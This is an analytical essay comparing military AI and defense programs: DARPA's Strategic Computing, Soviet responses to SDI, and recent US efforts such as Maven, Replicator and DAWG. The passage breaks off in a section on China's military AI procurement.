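Kahn wanted to fund basic technology and see what uses came of it. He liked to say that asking researchers to name the uses in advance was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find. Cooper thought that Congress and the generals would fund only things they could picture. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper's success in Washington largely to his willingness to name specific applications. While Kahn was in the hospital that fall, Cooper had a new recruit, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan.

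DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised a new generation of machine intelligence for "critical problems in defense." It offered the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, describes these systems as intended to appeal to the services. Kahn had first suggested an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had secret programs in that area, so DARPA moved the project onto land and gave it to the Army, which had not asked for it.

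The plan called for a vehicle that could cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour. At its first demonstration, in May 1985, it took almost 18 minutes to follow a kilometer of paved road. Shadows, dirt on the pavement and the low autumn sun interfered with its navigation. By November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometers an hour and could steer around plastic trash cans. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was too large, slow and white to survive on a battlefield. DARPA canceled it in April 1988.

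The Navy's project did much better because the Pacific Fleet's headquarters helped build it. Developers installed early versions near the operations room in Hawaii and ran them on the same data the staff received. By 1987 one program took 90 minutes to do planning work that had taken the staff 15 hours, and the Navy routinely used it to track which ships were ready for duty. Compartmentalization hampered a related system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. Its designers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearances, so the Navy stripped out the classified data before sending the software back, and the designers had to guess what information the system would need.

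The Air Force closely supervised work on the pilot's assistant. Two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell, paid half the cost because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter. Their commercial interest was in selling the airplane, and they could drop the AI if it didn't help.

DARPA's researchers also built some of the fastest parallel computers of the time, which split a problem among many processors, and a speech system that recognized 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy. They did not achieve machine intelligence, and they failed to create an all-purpose expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Computer vision fell furthest short of its goals.

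### Why Strategic Computing faded

The program had advocates, a rival and a budget, but its budget never reached the planned level.

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

The first shortfall arose largely because DARPA transferred some of the work to SDI. In December 1985, a new deficit law forced cuts across the government. Reagan exempted SDI and military personnel, so other defense programs had to absorb their share. Cooper's successors also had other priorities. The acting director, James Tegnalia, preferred weapons to computers and moved money into a program on tanks and antitank weapons. The next director, Robert Duncan, favored a proposed plane that would fly into the stratosphere. In 1987 the plane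 cost $100 million, almost as much as all of Strategic Computing.

By then Cooper, Kahn and Conway had all left. Cooper had promised to stay exactly four years, and he did. DARPA's managers tended not to stay long, and the agency tried to hand promising technology to the military services. Few people's careers depended on the program the way an officer's career in the Soviet 15th Directorate depended on germ weapons. A computer scientist who lost a Strategic Computing contract could often study the same problem with another grant.

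Some of these scientists cared more about the funding than about the program's stated purpose. At a conference in 1985 one participant said, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." Computer research kept its support. Around 1988 DARPA began moving the strongest parts of the program into a new effort called high performance computing, which aimed at scientific "grand challenges" instead of machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman judge that the strategy, and even the tactics, stayed the same. The momentum was in computer research, so an analyst would have seen it in DARPA's computing budget but not in the Army's robot program, which ended after four years.

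Gwern offers another explanation in *ARPA and SCI*, suggesting that the results were mixed because the technology was not yet ready for many of the goals. Some insiders instead blame the cuts, which did keep the vehicle and naval projects from getting the parallel computers they expected. But more computing power would not have solved the vision problem, because nobody knew how to write software that interpreted images as quickly and accurately as a person does. The United States had more money, skilled people and computer companies than any other country, so a forecast based on the usual measures of capacity would have predicted success.

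### The security case for Strategic Computing

The program had a respectable strategic argument behind it, part of which predated Kahn's proposal. In 1981 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed 17 technologies that could improve American weapons tenfold. It ranked machine intelligence eighth and supercomputers ninth. The Reagan administration wanted to compete with the Soviet Union in areas where Moscow couldn't respond in kind for at least five years, and computing was an obvious choice. Military electronics had also fallen behind commercial products. An executive at Westinghouse, a defense contractor, said that no American weapon had electronics as sophisticated as those in video games.

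This is a good argument for spending more on computers. It does much less to explain the robot vehicle or why the rival changed from draft to draft. DARPA designed the research first, then looked for military customers and a foreign rival. If deterrence had driven the program, we would expect DARPA to have designed it around a particular enemy.

Much of the evidence comes from the participants. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but never gave them full access to its files, and it withdrew its support before they finished. They got more documents from former employees' attics and basements than from the agency. Cooper's admission about Japan is believable because it does him little credit, but he may have enjoyed exaggerating how cleverly he sold the program.

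### Old Soviet projects with a new purpose

SDI was partly a collection of older projects. The White House gathered about $1.6 billion of existing missile defense research from across the government and added $400 million. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) treats SDI as an early attempt at military automation, since people could not react fast enough to stop incoming missiles. Cooper, who did not expect the technology to work in his lifetime, used SDI as a chance to get rid of as much of DARPA's missile defense research as he could.

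Soviet ministries did something similar two years later. *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, in Physics Today, points out that most writing on Star Wars has relied on American sources. For *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig used the papers of Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee staff member whose notes also cover the germ weapons program.

Soviet leaders denounced Reagan's plan at once, but at first it had little effect on what they built. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) scheduled about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none on anything linked to SDI. The defense industry was more enthusiastic and had a proposal ready by the summer of 1985. On July 15, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two enormous research and development packages. The radio industry ministry received D-20, which covered ground-based missile defenses. The ministry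 of general machine building, which made missiles and spacecraft, received SK-1000, which covered space weapons.

Most of the projects in these packages already existed. SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite then in development, among them the Mir space station, a heavy rocket and navigation satellites. Podvig thinks the industry probably saw the label as a way to get resources more reliably. The government committed only to having the technology ready by 1995, in case it decided to deploy a defence.

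The histories of individual projects, including some that the ministries added later, show how loosely many of them were connected to SDI.

| Project | Purpose | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skif | Attack satellites with a laser in orbit | 1976 | Test craft failed to reach orbit in 1987 |
| A-135 | Defend Moscow against missiles | Approved in 1978 | Entered experimental service in 1989 |
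| Kontakt | Attack satellites with a rocket from a fighter jet | 1984 | Interceptor never flew |
| IS-MU | Upgrade an older antisatellite weapon | 1984 or earlier | In service from 1991 to 1993 |
| Naryad-V | Attack satellites with interceptors launched from missile silos | 1985 | One test flight in 1990 |
| Albatros | Evade defenses with a gliding warhead | 1987 | Missile canceled in 1989; glider flew in 1990 |

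Albatros is the best evidence of a design bureau acting in its own interest. NPO Mashinostroyeniya, which proposed it, was the only Soviet missile bureau with no intercontinental missile in development. A warhead that could glide past American defenses gave the bureau a reason to build such a missile.

Kontakt is evidence for the opposite view. The United States tested a similar weapon twice in 1984, and the Soviet leadership approved Kontakt two weeks after the second test. The American weapon was not part of SDI, and Soviet industry didn't claim it was. Designers argued that they needed whatever the Americans had, an argument that had long worked in Moscow.

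### Why cheaper countermeasures won

Soviet experts had doubted SDI from early on. The VPK set up a commission under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, which concluded that prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union knew some of the difficulties from experience, having ended its own work on lasers for missile defense in 1978 after disappointing results. The skeptics did not stop the July 1985 decision, and they may have helped the industry's case by recommending more research on beam weapons.

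Politics changed the outcome after Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986. They came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days after the meeting, the Politburo asked the military and industry for ways to counter an American missile defence. In July 1987 the ministries presented two packages, one to help Soviet missiles get through and the other to attack American satellites.

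The countermeasures were fairly simple. A missile is an easy target while its engines are burning, so faster-burning engines would leave the defense less time. Spinning the missile would keep a laser from heating one spot for long. Engineers also studied giving a large missile eight second stages, so the defense would face many targets early in the flight. Soviet officials estimated that the satellite package would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000.

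The industry had little reason to resist, because the same two ministries managed the cheaper packages. The measures for missiles could also wait for the next generation of weapons, due in the mid-1990s, so they didn't disrupt production plans. The Soviet Union never used any of them, but knowing that it could was enough for Gorbachev to sign arms agreements without first stopping SDI.

The expensive projects then lost their protectors. Skif had been one of the government's highest priorities in 1985, and the government had rushed to launch it even though the craft was little more than a mock-up. By February 1987 it looked like an embarrassment for Soviet diplomats who were trying to keep weapons out of space, and officials canceled every experiment that resembled a weapons test. That May a software error sent the craft back into the atmosphere, and by September all work on its successor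 had stopped.

### Did Soviet leaders fear SDI?

Soviet leaders had reason to take the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) seriously. If the United States struck first and destroyed most Soviet missiles, even an imperfect defence might stop the few that remained. The United States was also deploying missiles in Europe, a short flight from Soviet territory, and in 1985 Washington was debating whether to abandon the limits in an existing arms treaty. Gorbachev gave up a possible agreement at Reykjavik because of SDI, which he is unlikely to have done if he thought it harmless.

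Fear explains why the leadership was willing to approve a response, but not what the 1985 packages contained. According to Podvig, the industry normally made decisions about weapons without considering how they would affect the stability of the nuclear balance. He found no direct evidence that SDI sped up Skif in 1984, and thinks a more likely reason is that the rocket meant to carry it was nearly ready. He also argues that responding to SDI probably added little cost, since few of the projects were new and most never got beyond plans on paper, though many Americans believe SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union by forcing it into a race. Soviet military accounts are too unreliable to settle the question, so he relies mainly on what the bureaus built and flew.

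### The five questions for both programs

Strategic Computing and the Soviet packages of 1985 were each proposed by the people who would do the work. The countermeasures of 1987 are a partial exception because the Politburo asked for them, although some of the core projects had begun by 1984.

DARPA had no plan for how the military would use AI when it first asked for money. Kahn's 1982 paper left most military applications to a later program. The Soviet packages of 1985 were insurance against a decision that might never come. Planning for the countermeasures was much more serious. A Soviet memo from early 1987 covered four cases, which differed in which arms treaties each side kept and whether it had already halved its number of missiles. This memo is the closest either program came to deterrence logic.

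Strategic Computing's budget fell in 1986 because of the American deficit, not because of any change in Japan or the Soviet Union. Soviet effort responded somewhat more to changes in the threat. Moscow's missile defense lost priority in 1987, when a coming treaty was expected to remove the American missiles in Europe that the system was partly designed to stop. But the military began installing the system's interceptors in 1990 and finished in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

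Both programs had outside critics with real expertise, which Biopreparat never had. In the United States, the Defense Science Board studied military uses of advanced computing under Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist who met Ovchinnikov the following year. Two members dissented, including Robert Everett, who had helped develop the country's computerized air defenses and thought the military needed to understand its problems better more than it needed faster computers. But DARPA had paid for the study, and the report appeared in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the program. Velikhov's commission formed its doubts in time, but it included representatives of the defense industry. Its findings carried little weight until Gorbachev wanted an agreement with Washington, which suggests that independent advice matters most when a leader already has a reason to listen.

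Budget cuts, departing managers and persistent technical problems gradually weakened Strategic Computing. Soviet ministries rarely canceled a project formally. They let it run out of money and political support, and the country's collapse ended many of the remaining projects. The industry still fought for the projects it favored. When the Foreign Ministry tried to end the IS-MU antisatellite weapon in 1989 and 1990, its defenders argued that the country needed it either to destroy American satellites or to trade away in negotiations. The Albatros glider lasted longest. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as a response to a newer American missile defense.

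## Military AI in the United States since 2017

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, had a military customer from the start, whereas the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 started with research and then looked for military customers. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and the Pentagon wanted software that could show them where to look.

In a May 2026 statement to Congress, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled that Project Maven's software could find objects in the footage, but that this wasn't enough because analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The Maven team then placed engineers in military units and designed the tools around how people there made decisions. Google worked on the project but chose not to renew its contract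 after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System.

American forces have used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. They struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). An official at the agency that analyzes satellite images said image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had raised it to 5,000.

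Maven is the clearest American case of adoption, meaning forces use the technology and work differently because of it. But Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research group GovAI, thinks the change is limited. The strikes were faster and more numerous, but they did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights.

### Offices that kept losing their independence

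The Pentagon created the Joint AI Center in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, went to the House subcommittee that funds defense and left feeling as if he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes." He wanted room to experiment, but the members wanted a line-by-line account of his request.

In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center with other offices to form the Chief Digital and AI Office. Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability* reports that the old offices stopped operating independently. The new office reported to the deputy secretary of defense until 2025, when the department moved it under the research and engineering chief. Some analysts warned that the move could reduce its influence, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), though the office's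 acting deputy, Andrew Mapes, said it had let the office work faster.

The work of these offices grew even though they failed to defend their own territory, which is how an office survives in the simplest version of bureaucratic momentum. By May 2026, GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, had over 1.2 million users. That figure is weak evidence of how much anyone relied on the models, and the department had trained only about 30,000 people.

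### Replicator and the group that replaced it

In 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a program that was supposed to field several thousand cheap, expendable drones within two years to counter China. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while many of the expendable drones used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

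Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. Hicks had given the program no budget of its own, hoping to avoid "new bureaucracy." The military services therefore paid for it and insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade aircraft and its munition. The program had a foreign rival and the support of the department's second-ranking official, but it depended on organizations with other priorities.

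The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025. Defense One (2026) attributes this to criticism in Congress, unsteady funding and the lack of a permanent place in the department. Replicator's work went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. Some of the increase may be a change in accounting, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combined all spending on unmanned systems for the first time.

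Congress may not provide most of the money. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion of it through reconciliation, a procedure that bypasses the regular defense spending bill. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026) reports that reconciliation looked increasingly unlikely to pass. If it fails, that would leave the $1 billion in the regular request, which is still more than four times the previous year's budget. The group's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, told a conference in September that without "something" from Congress, "the momentum that we have created" would fade.

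| Effort | Money | What forces had received |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | $2.3 billion requested for 2027, shared with a related targeting network | Over 50,000 users by May 2026 |
| GenAI.mil | Part of a wider AI budget | Over 1.2 million users by May 2026 |
| Replicator | Taken from the services' budgets | Hundreds of drones by August 2025 |
| DAWG | $225.9 million for 2026; $54.6 billion requested for 2027 | Classified |
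| AI Arsenal (data centers and computing) | $46 billion requested for 2027, all through reconciliation | Planned large centers not yet built |

The 2027 budget requests measure how actively the United States is pursuing military AI, but they are still only requests. *FY2027 Defense Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that Congress had passed neither of the two main defense bills for fiscal 2027 by September 3, 2026. In mid-October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in reconciliation money for drones and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

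### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum setting out a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's secondary name for the Defense Department.) He ordered seven projects, including one on drone swarms and another on AI agents that help plan and carry out attacks. Each project had one leader, reported progress monthly and had to give a first demonstration within six months.

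Much of the strategy aimed to remove bureaucratic obstacles. Hegseth created a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. He told every service chief and regional commander to appoint an AI lead, and warned that exercises without meaningful use of AI could lose funding. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

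Hegseth called military AI a race, but the public part of the strategy does not name China or any other rival. He tied one deadline to companies' own release schedules, requiring suppliers to make their newest models available to the military within 30 days of public release. He also wrote that commercial innovation was driving the race. This fits the capacity explanation, since the department was rushing to use what American companies had already built. A classified annex may contain a more specific argument about threats.

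### China, Ukraine and Iran

If deterrence logic explains American spending, money and deadlines should follow what officials believe about particular enemies. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists deterring China as one of four main priorities. But only a small part of the $1.45 trillion request is labeled as China-related, mainly $11.7 billion for forces and bases in the Pacific and $2 billion for Taiwan. These amounts understate spending aimed at China, because bombers, submarines and drones would also matter in a war over Taiwan. The public budget therefore doesn't show how much of the AI money is a response to China.

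To argue for the AI Arsenal, Stanley told Congress that the Chinese state had invested an estimated $150 billion to $300 billion in energy and computing for AI over recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated American federal investment. Earlier in the same statement, he had noted that private spending on AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion in 2025 alone. Omitting private spending from the comparison makes the United States look far behind when it may be well ahead. This is a mild form of threat inflation, though he was evidently not hiding anything, since his statement includes both figures.

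The war in Ukraine has had a more visible influence on the drone programs. In opening remarks at a Senate hearing in March 2026, the speaker said the war had changed modern warfare forever. Hegseth cited Ukraine when he announced a new drone command in September. Stanley and Marks both complained about the cost of defending against cheap drones, and Marks said that a $100,000 drone could attack a $2 billion ship.

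The 2027 budget request fits this lesson fairly well. It includes $20.6 billion for defenses against drones, which American forces and their partners have recently faced. Iranian drones and missiles also struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war with Iran. But the war cannot explain why the current push began, because President Trump ordered the military to buy cheap American drones in June 2025, and Hegseth signed the AI strategy about seven weeks before the fighting started.

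LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone, is a direct copy of the Iranian Shahed. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Deterrence logic would predict this response to an enemy's weapon. The contract was worth less than a thousandth of what the Pentagon later requested for DAWG.

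### The new drone office and command

Replicator was meant to work without a bureaucracy, but on June 29, 2026, Hegseth gave its successors a powerful one. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) sets out the powers of a new office that oversees DAWG and most drone programs. The office's director can change the services' budget plans for drones, hire staff directly and ignore hiring freezes.

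The director also controls much of the information about the drones. He or she oversees their testing, decides when they are ready for mass production, may classify information about them and leads discussions of them with Congress. Hegseth wanted one person in charge so that the work would go faster, and Replicator's failure shows why. But the office now has a reason to report success and considerable influence over what outsiders learn. The director can stop the military from fielding a bad system, and a board under the deputy secretary provides some supervision, though its named members are all senior figures in the department.

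In September Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he hopes to establish by October 2027 with help from Congress. It would have a four-star commander. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the services would create career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Officers who build careers in these commands will have a personal stake in the mission, and Army officers who fought change have usually had a stake in an older mission.

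Reconciliation gives the armed services committees a larger role and the appropriations committees a smaller one. The appropriators have objected, and Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, told the Air Force to put its priorities in the regular budget or an emergency request. He was protecting his committee's authority, but he also had a good argument, because the previous reconciliation law provided about $152 billion for defense without the usual documents explaining how the money matched specific budget lines.

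The Pentagon's comptroller described reconciliation money as a "one-time plus up," although it was meant to pay for a permanent command. Officials were more candid about Golden Dome, a missile defense program that also depends on reconciliation. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), they promised that $17.1 billion would create "irreversible momentum." In November, Senate appropriators cut the request sharply in a draft bill. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the appropriators thought relying on reconciliation threatened the program.

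### Companies that sell the warning and the weapon

Some of the people who warn most forcefully about AI in war also sell military AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has compared its effect on warfare to that of nuclear weapons, and his companies make drones. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that an arsenal of AI weapons could prevent a third world war. In September Hegseth chose Luckey and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, to help direct Project Meridian, a study of future warfare and the technologies the military will need. The third director is Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House.

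This resembles the alliance Sagan described between weapons scientists and military patrons, except that the scientists now own companies. Investors also have money at stake. Venture capital investment in defense technology rose from $7 billion a year a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025.

Two of Project Meridian's three directors could profit from its findings, which is a problem because a study like this will influence which threats get attention. The warnings may still be true, and Schmidt's drones have flown thousands of missions in Ukraine, which is better evidence than most contractors can offer. Shanahan also worries about the companies' political power. He said that as firms like Anduril grow, they may try to "buy their competition or destroy them in the halls of the White House."

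### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler uses a program he took part in to explain why new technology spreads slowly through the American military. In 2006 an Army task force in Iraq paired Apache helicopters with drones. A. T. Ball, who commanded the aviation brigade involved, said missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone. In 2014 the Army tried to build on this by pairing Apaches with the Shadow, an aging drone that took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather the helicopters could handle.

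The pairing did not work, and some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. But the Army continued it until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the idea. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing that it would end.

This small-scale bureaucratic momentum came from an organization that was also resisting drones. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center said that buying too many would "start taking away from manned platforms." Steckler concludes that the military resists new methods but finds it hard to stop using those it has adopted.

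He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, using autonomous drones as his main example.

| Barrier | Example | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best image recognition models that run on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems could remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Resistance would last for a while, then give way |
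| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared responsibility for the Switchblade | Decisions would speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Most would fall quickly |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers need batteries and minerals from China | Output would rise, but key parts would still be missing |
| Testing and evaluation | A Navy robot helicopter flew within a year of its contract but needed six more years of testing | Testing would speed up, with some minimum standard |
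| Integration | A warship captain facing Houthi attacks delayed an AI update that he did not trust | Training and new doctrine would still take months or years |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Approval would be faster, but people would still limit the pace |

Steckler thinks these barriers will be hard to overcome quickly unless the country's survival is at stake. A total war with a rival such as China would reduce most of them, but by then it might be too late to build the factories and train the troops. Ukraine's experience supports the claim that a war for survival reduces such barriers. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a drone, and now it can do so in two weeks. Senior Ukrainian leaders also resisted small piloted drones until soldiers at the front demanded them.

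Some barriers have fallen sooner, however. Stanley reported that the number of people using the military's AI systems increased fourfold during the war with Iran, which did not threaten America's survival. LUCAS reached combat in under a year. Steckler accepts that software spreads more easily than robots, and he chose autonomous drones partly because they are among the hardest cases. He based his list on interviews and his own service, so it is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how large they are. But if he is right about physical weapons, a rivalry can raise budgets for years before it changes what most units do.

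Steckler wants to keep some barriers because they protect soldiers from weapons that don't work. The Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine partly because its early tests had not prepared it for heavy jamming. Yet in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent. Steckler also wants people to remain responsible for the use of force. An investigation is under way into an airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed over 175 children and teachers, although he does not claim that AI chose the target.

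### Private expertise and state control

Governments once developed many of their most important weapons in their own laboratories, but private companies have most of the expertise in AI. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that this creates a dilemma, because companies innovate best when the state leaves them alone, but the state then has less control over what they build, who else gets it and how people use it.

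They distinguish four ways a state can manage the problem, and expect its choice to depend on how fast technology changes and how strongly the state competes with others.

| | Moderate competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Develop technology together with companies | Build the state's own capacity |
| **Strong technological change** | Rely on voluntary guidelines | Impose binding rules, with penalties |

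Fast change makes a state depend more on private experts, while competition makes it less willing to let them decide for themselves. When both pressures are strong, the state wants more expertise and more control, and binding rules are a compromise. Johansen and Kruck find that the United States has moved from joint development to voluntary guidelines, then to attempts to build state capacity, and finally to binding rules. Each arrangement leaves officials dissatisfied, so none lasts.

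The events of 2026 fit part of this theory. Hegseth wanted the companies' newest models within 30 days and wanted to dictate how the military could use them. But the planned AI Arsenal would also expand the state's own capacity, with large government computing centers able to train models on classified data. Johansen and Kruck allow for such overlap, which makes the theory more realistic but harder to disprove. Their measure of competition includes what officials perceive, so we cannot use it to determine whether a foreign threat is real or exaggerated.

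### When Anthropic set limits

In the January strategy, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

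Two federal courts reached conflicting conclusions about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that a federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on October 13. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

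The government was willing to lose Anthropic as a supplier, even though a government official said its model had helped Maven process five times as many targets. This is only weak evidence that officials cared more about authority than about military strength, because the government had other suppliers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each signed Pentagon contracts without the limits Anthropic wanted, and then faced criticism and resignations. Refusing Anthropic's terms may therefore have done little to reduce military strength. The dispute would have been a much better test of the government's priorities if Anthropic had been the only company able to do the work.

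Deterrence logic can explain part of the government's position. A commander would not want a supplier to be able to veto an operation during a war, and the appeals court took that kind of worry seriously. It explains less about the government's position on surveillance, because a limit on watching Americans would do little to weaken the country against China. The Pentagon's own policy also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The two sides may therefore have disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. Johansen and Kruck anticipate such a fight for control in their theory, but they worry mainly about companies misusing technology or failing to deliver it, whereas here a company was trying to restrain the state.

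### What classification hides

Marks told the September conference that all of DAWG's systems are classified. The public knows that the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for the group, but not which weapons it has, how many of them work or which enemy they are for. DAWG is less secret than Biopreparat, which hid its existence as well as its weapons, but outsiders can still follow its pursuit of weapons much more easily than their adoption.

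Even the budget figures are incomplete, because the Congressional Research Service leaves classified funding out of its analysis. The AI strategy also has a classified annex that covers further projects. Secrecy may be necessary, since an enemy who knew how a drone navigated could learn to jam it, but secrecy also makes a failed program harder to recognize. Reporters could tell that Replicator had missed its target because Hicks had announced the target publicly.

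### The five questions for American military AI

Maven began in response to a request from people overwhelmed by their work. Hicks and later Hegseth pushed the larger programs from the top, often against the habits of the services, whereas scientists had persuaded the Soviet leadership to back Biopreparat. Technology companies have influenced the current American programs, but the public evidence does not show that the companies originated them.

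Unlike Replicator, Maven also had a plan for use before it grew. The units that received Replicator's drones got no new doctrine explaining how to fight with them. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG five months before Hegseth announced the command that is supposed to combine buying drones with using them.

The United States has responded unevenly to foreign threats. Replicator was a response to China but delivered little. Spending on defenses against drones is a reasonable response to Ukraine and Iran, but the Army kept its failed Shadow program going for three years after Russia's full-scale invasion had shown what cheaper drones could do.

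The programs have had more independent review than Biopreparat did. Legislators, courts, congressional researchers and reporters have questioned some part of them. But most of these reviewers cannot see the classified results, and the Pentagon has weakened the testing office whose staff could see them.

Replicator ended because it delivered too little and had neither a budget nor a permanent home. Its successor has a budget and staff, and may soon have a four-star command and officers who owe their careers to it. It is too early to say whether its own momentum now sustains the program, because the threats that officials cite remain. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending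 on drones. Such cuts would set the new organizations against the services and contractors that depend on those weapons.

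## Military AI in China, Russia and Ukraine

China, Russia and Ukraine are all developing military AI, but under different pressures. China is at peace and measures itself against the United States. Russia is fighting a war it started, and Ukraine is fighting to survive it. Comparing them helps separate the effects of foreign threats from those of organizations.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernization into three stages, which *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains. Mechanization meant adding modern machinery. Informatization means connecting forces through networks and data, and intelligentization means using AI and other new technologies to analyze that data, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. The PLA is now working on the second and third stages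 together.

The Chinese doctrine of "system destruction warfare" calls for paralyzing an enemy by striking the points its forces depend on, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. In "multi-domain precision warfare," AI helps find those points. The doctrine suits a war against the United States, whose forces rely heavily on satellites and networks, but it is too general to show which AI systems the PLA needs.

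In 2020, China officially made intelligentization part of President Xi Jinping's plan to modernize the PLA by 2035, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. The aim therefore predates the purchases that researchers have studied most closely.

### What the PLA asks for

Probasco and her coauthors work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They collected more than 9,000 public requests that the PLA issued to companies in 2023 and 2024 for AI-related goods and services. None was for a major weapon. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to combine reports from many sensors, recommend targets or spot intruders on a computer network.

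Probasco and colleagues noticed many requests for ways to find American ships and submarines and to counter American satellites, which fits deterrence logic. They did not count the requests by purpose, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so this emphasis rests on their judgment.

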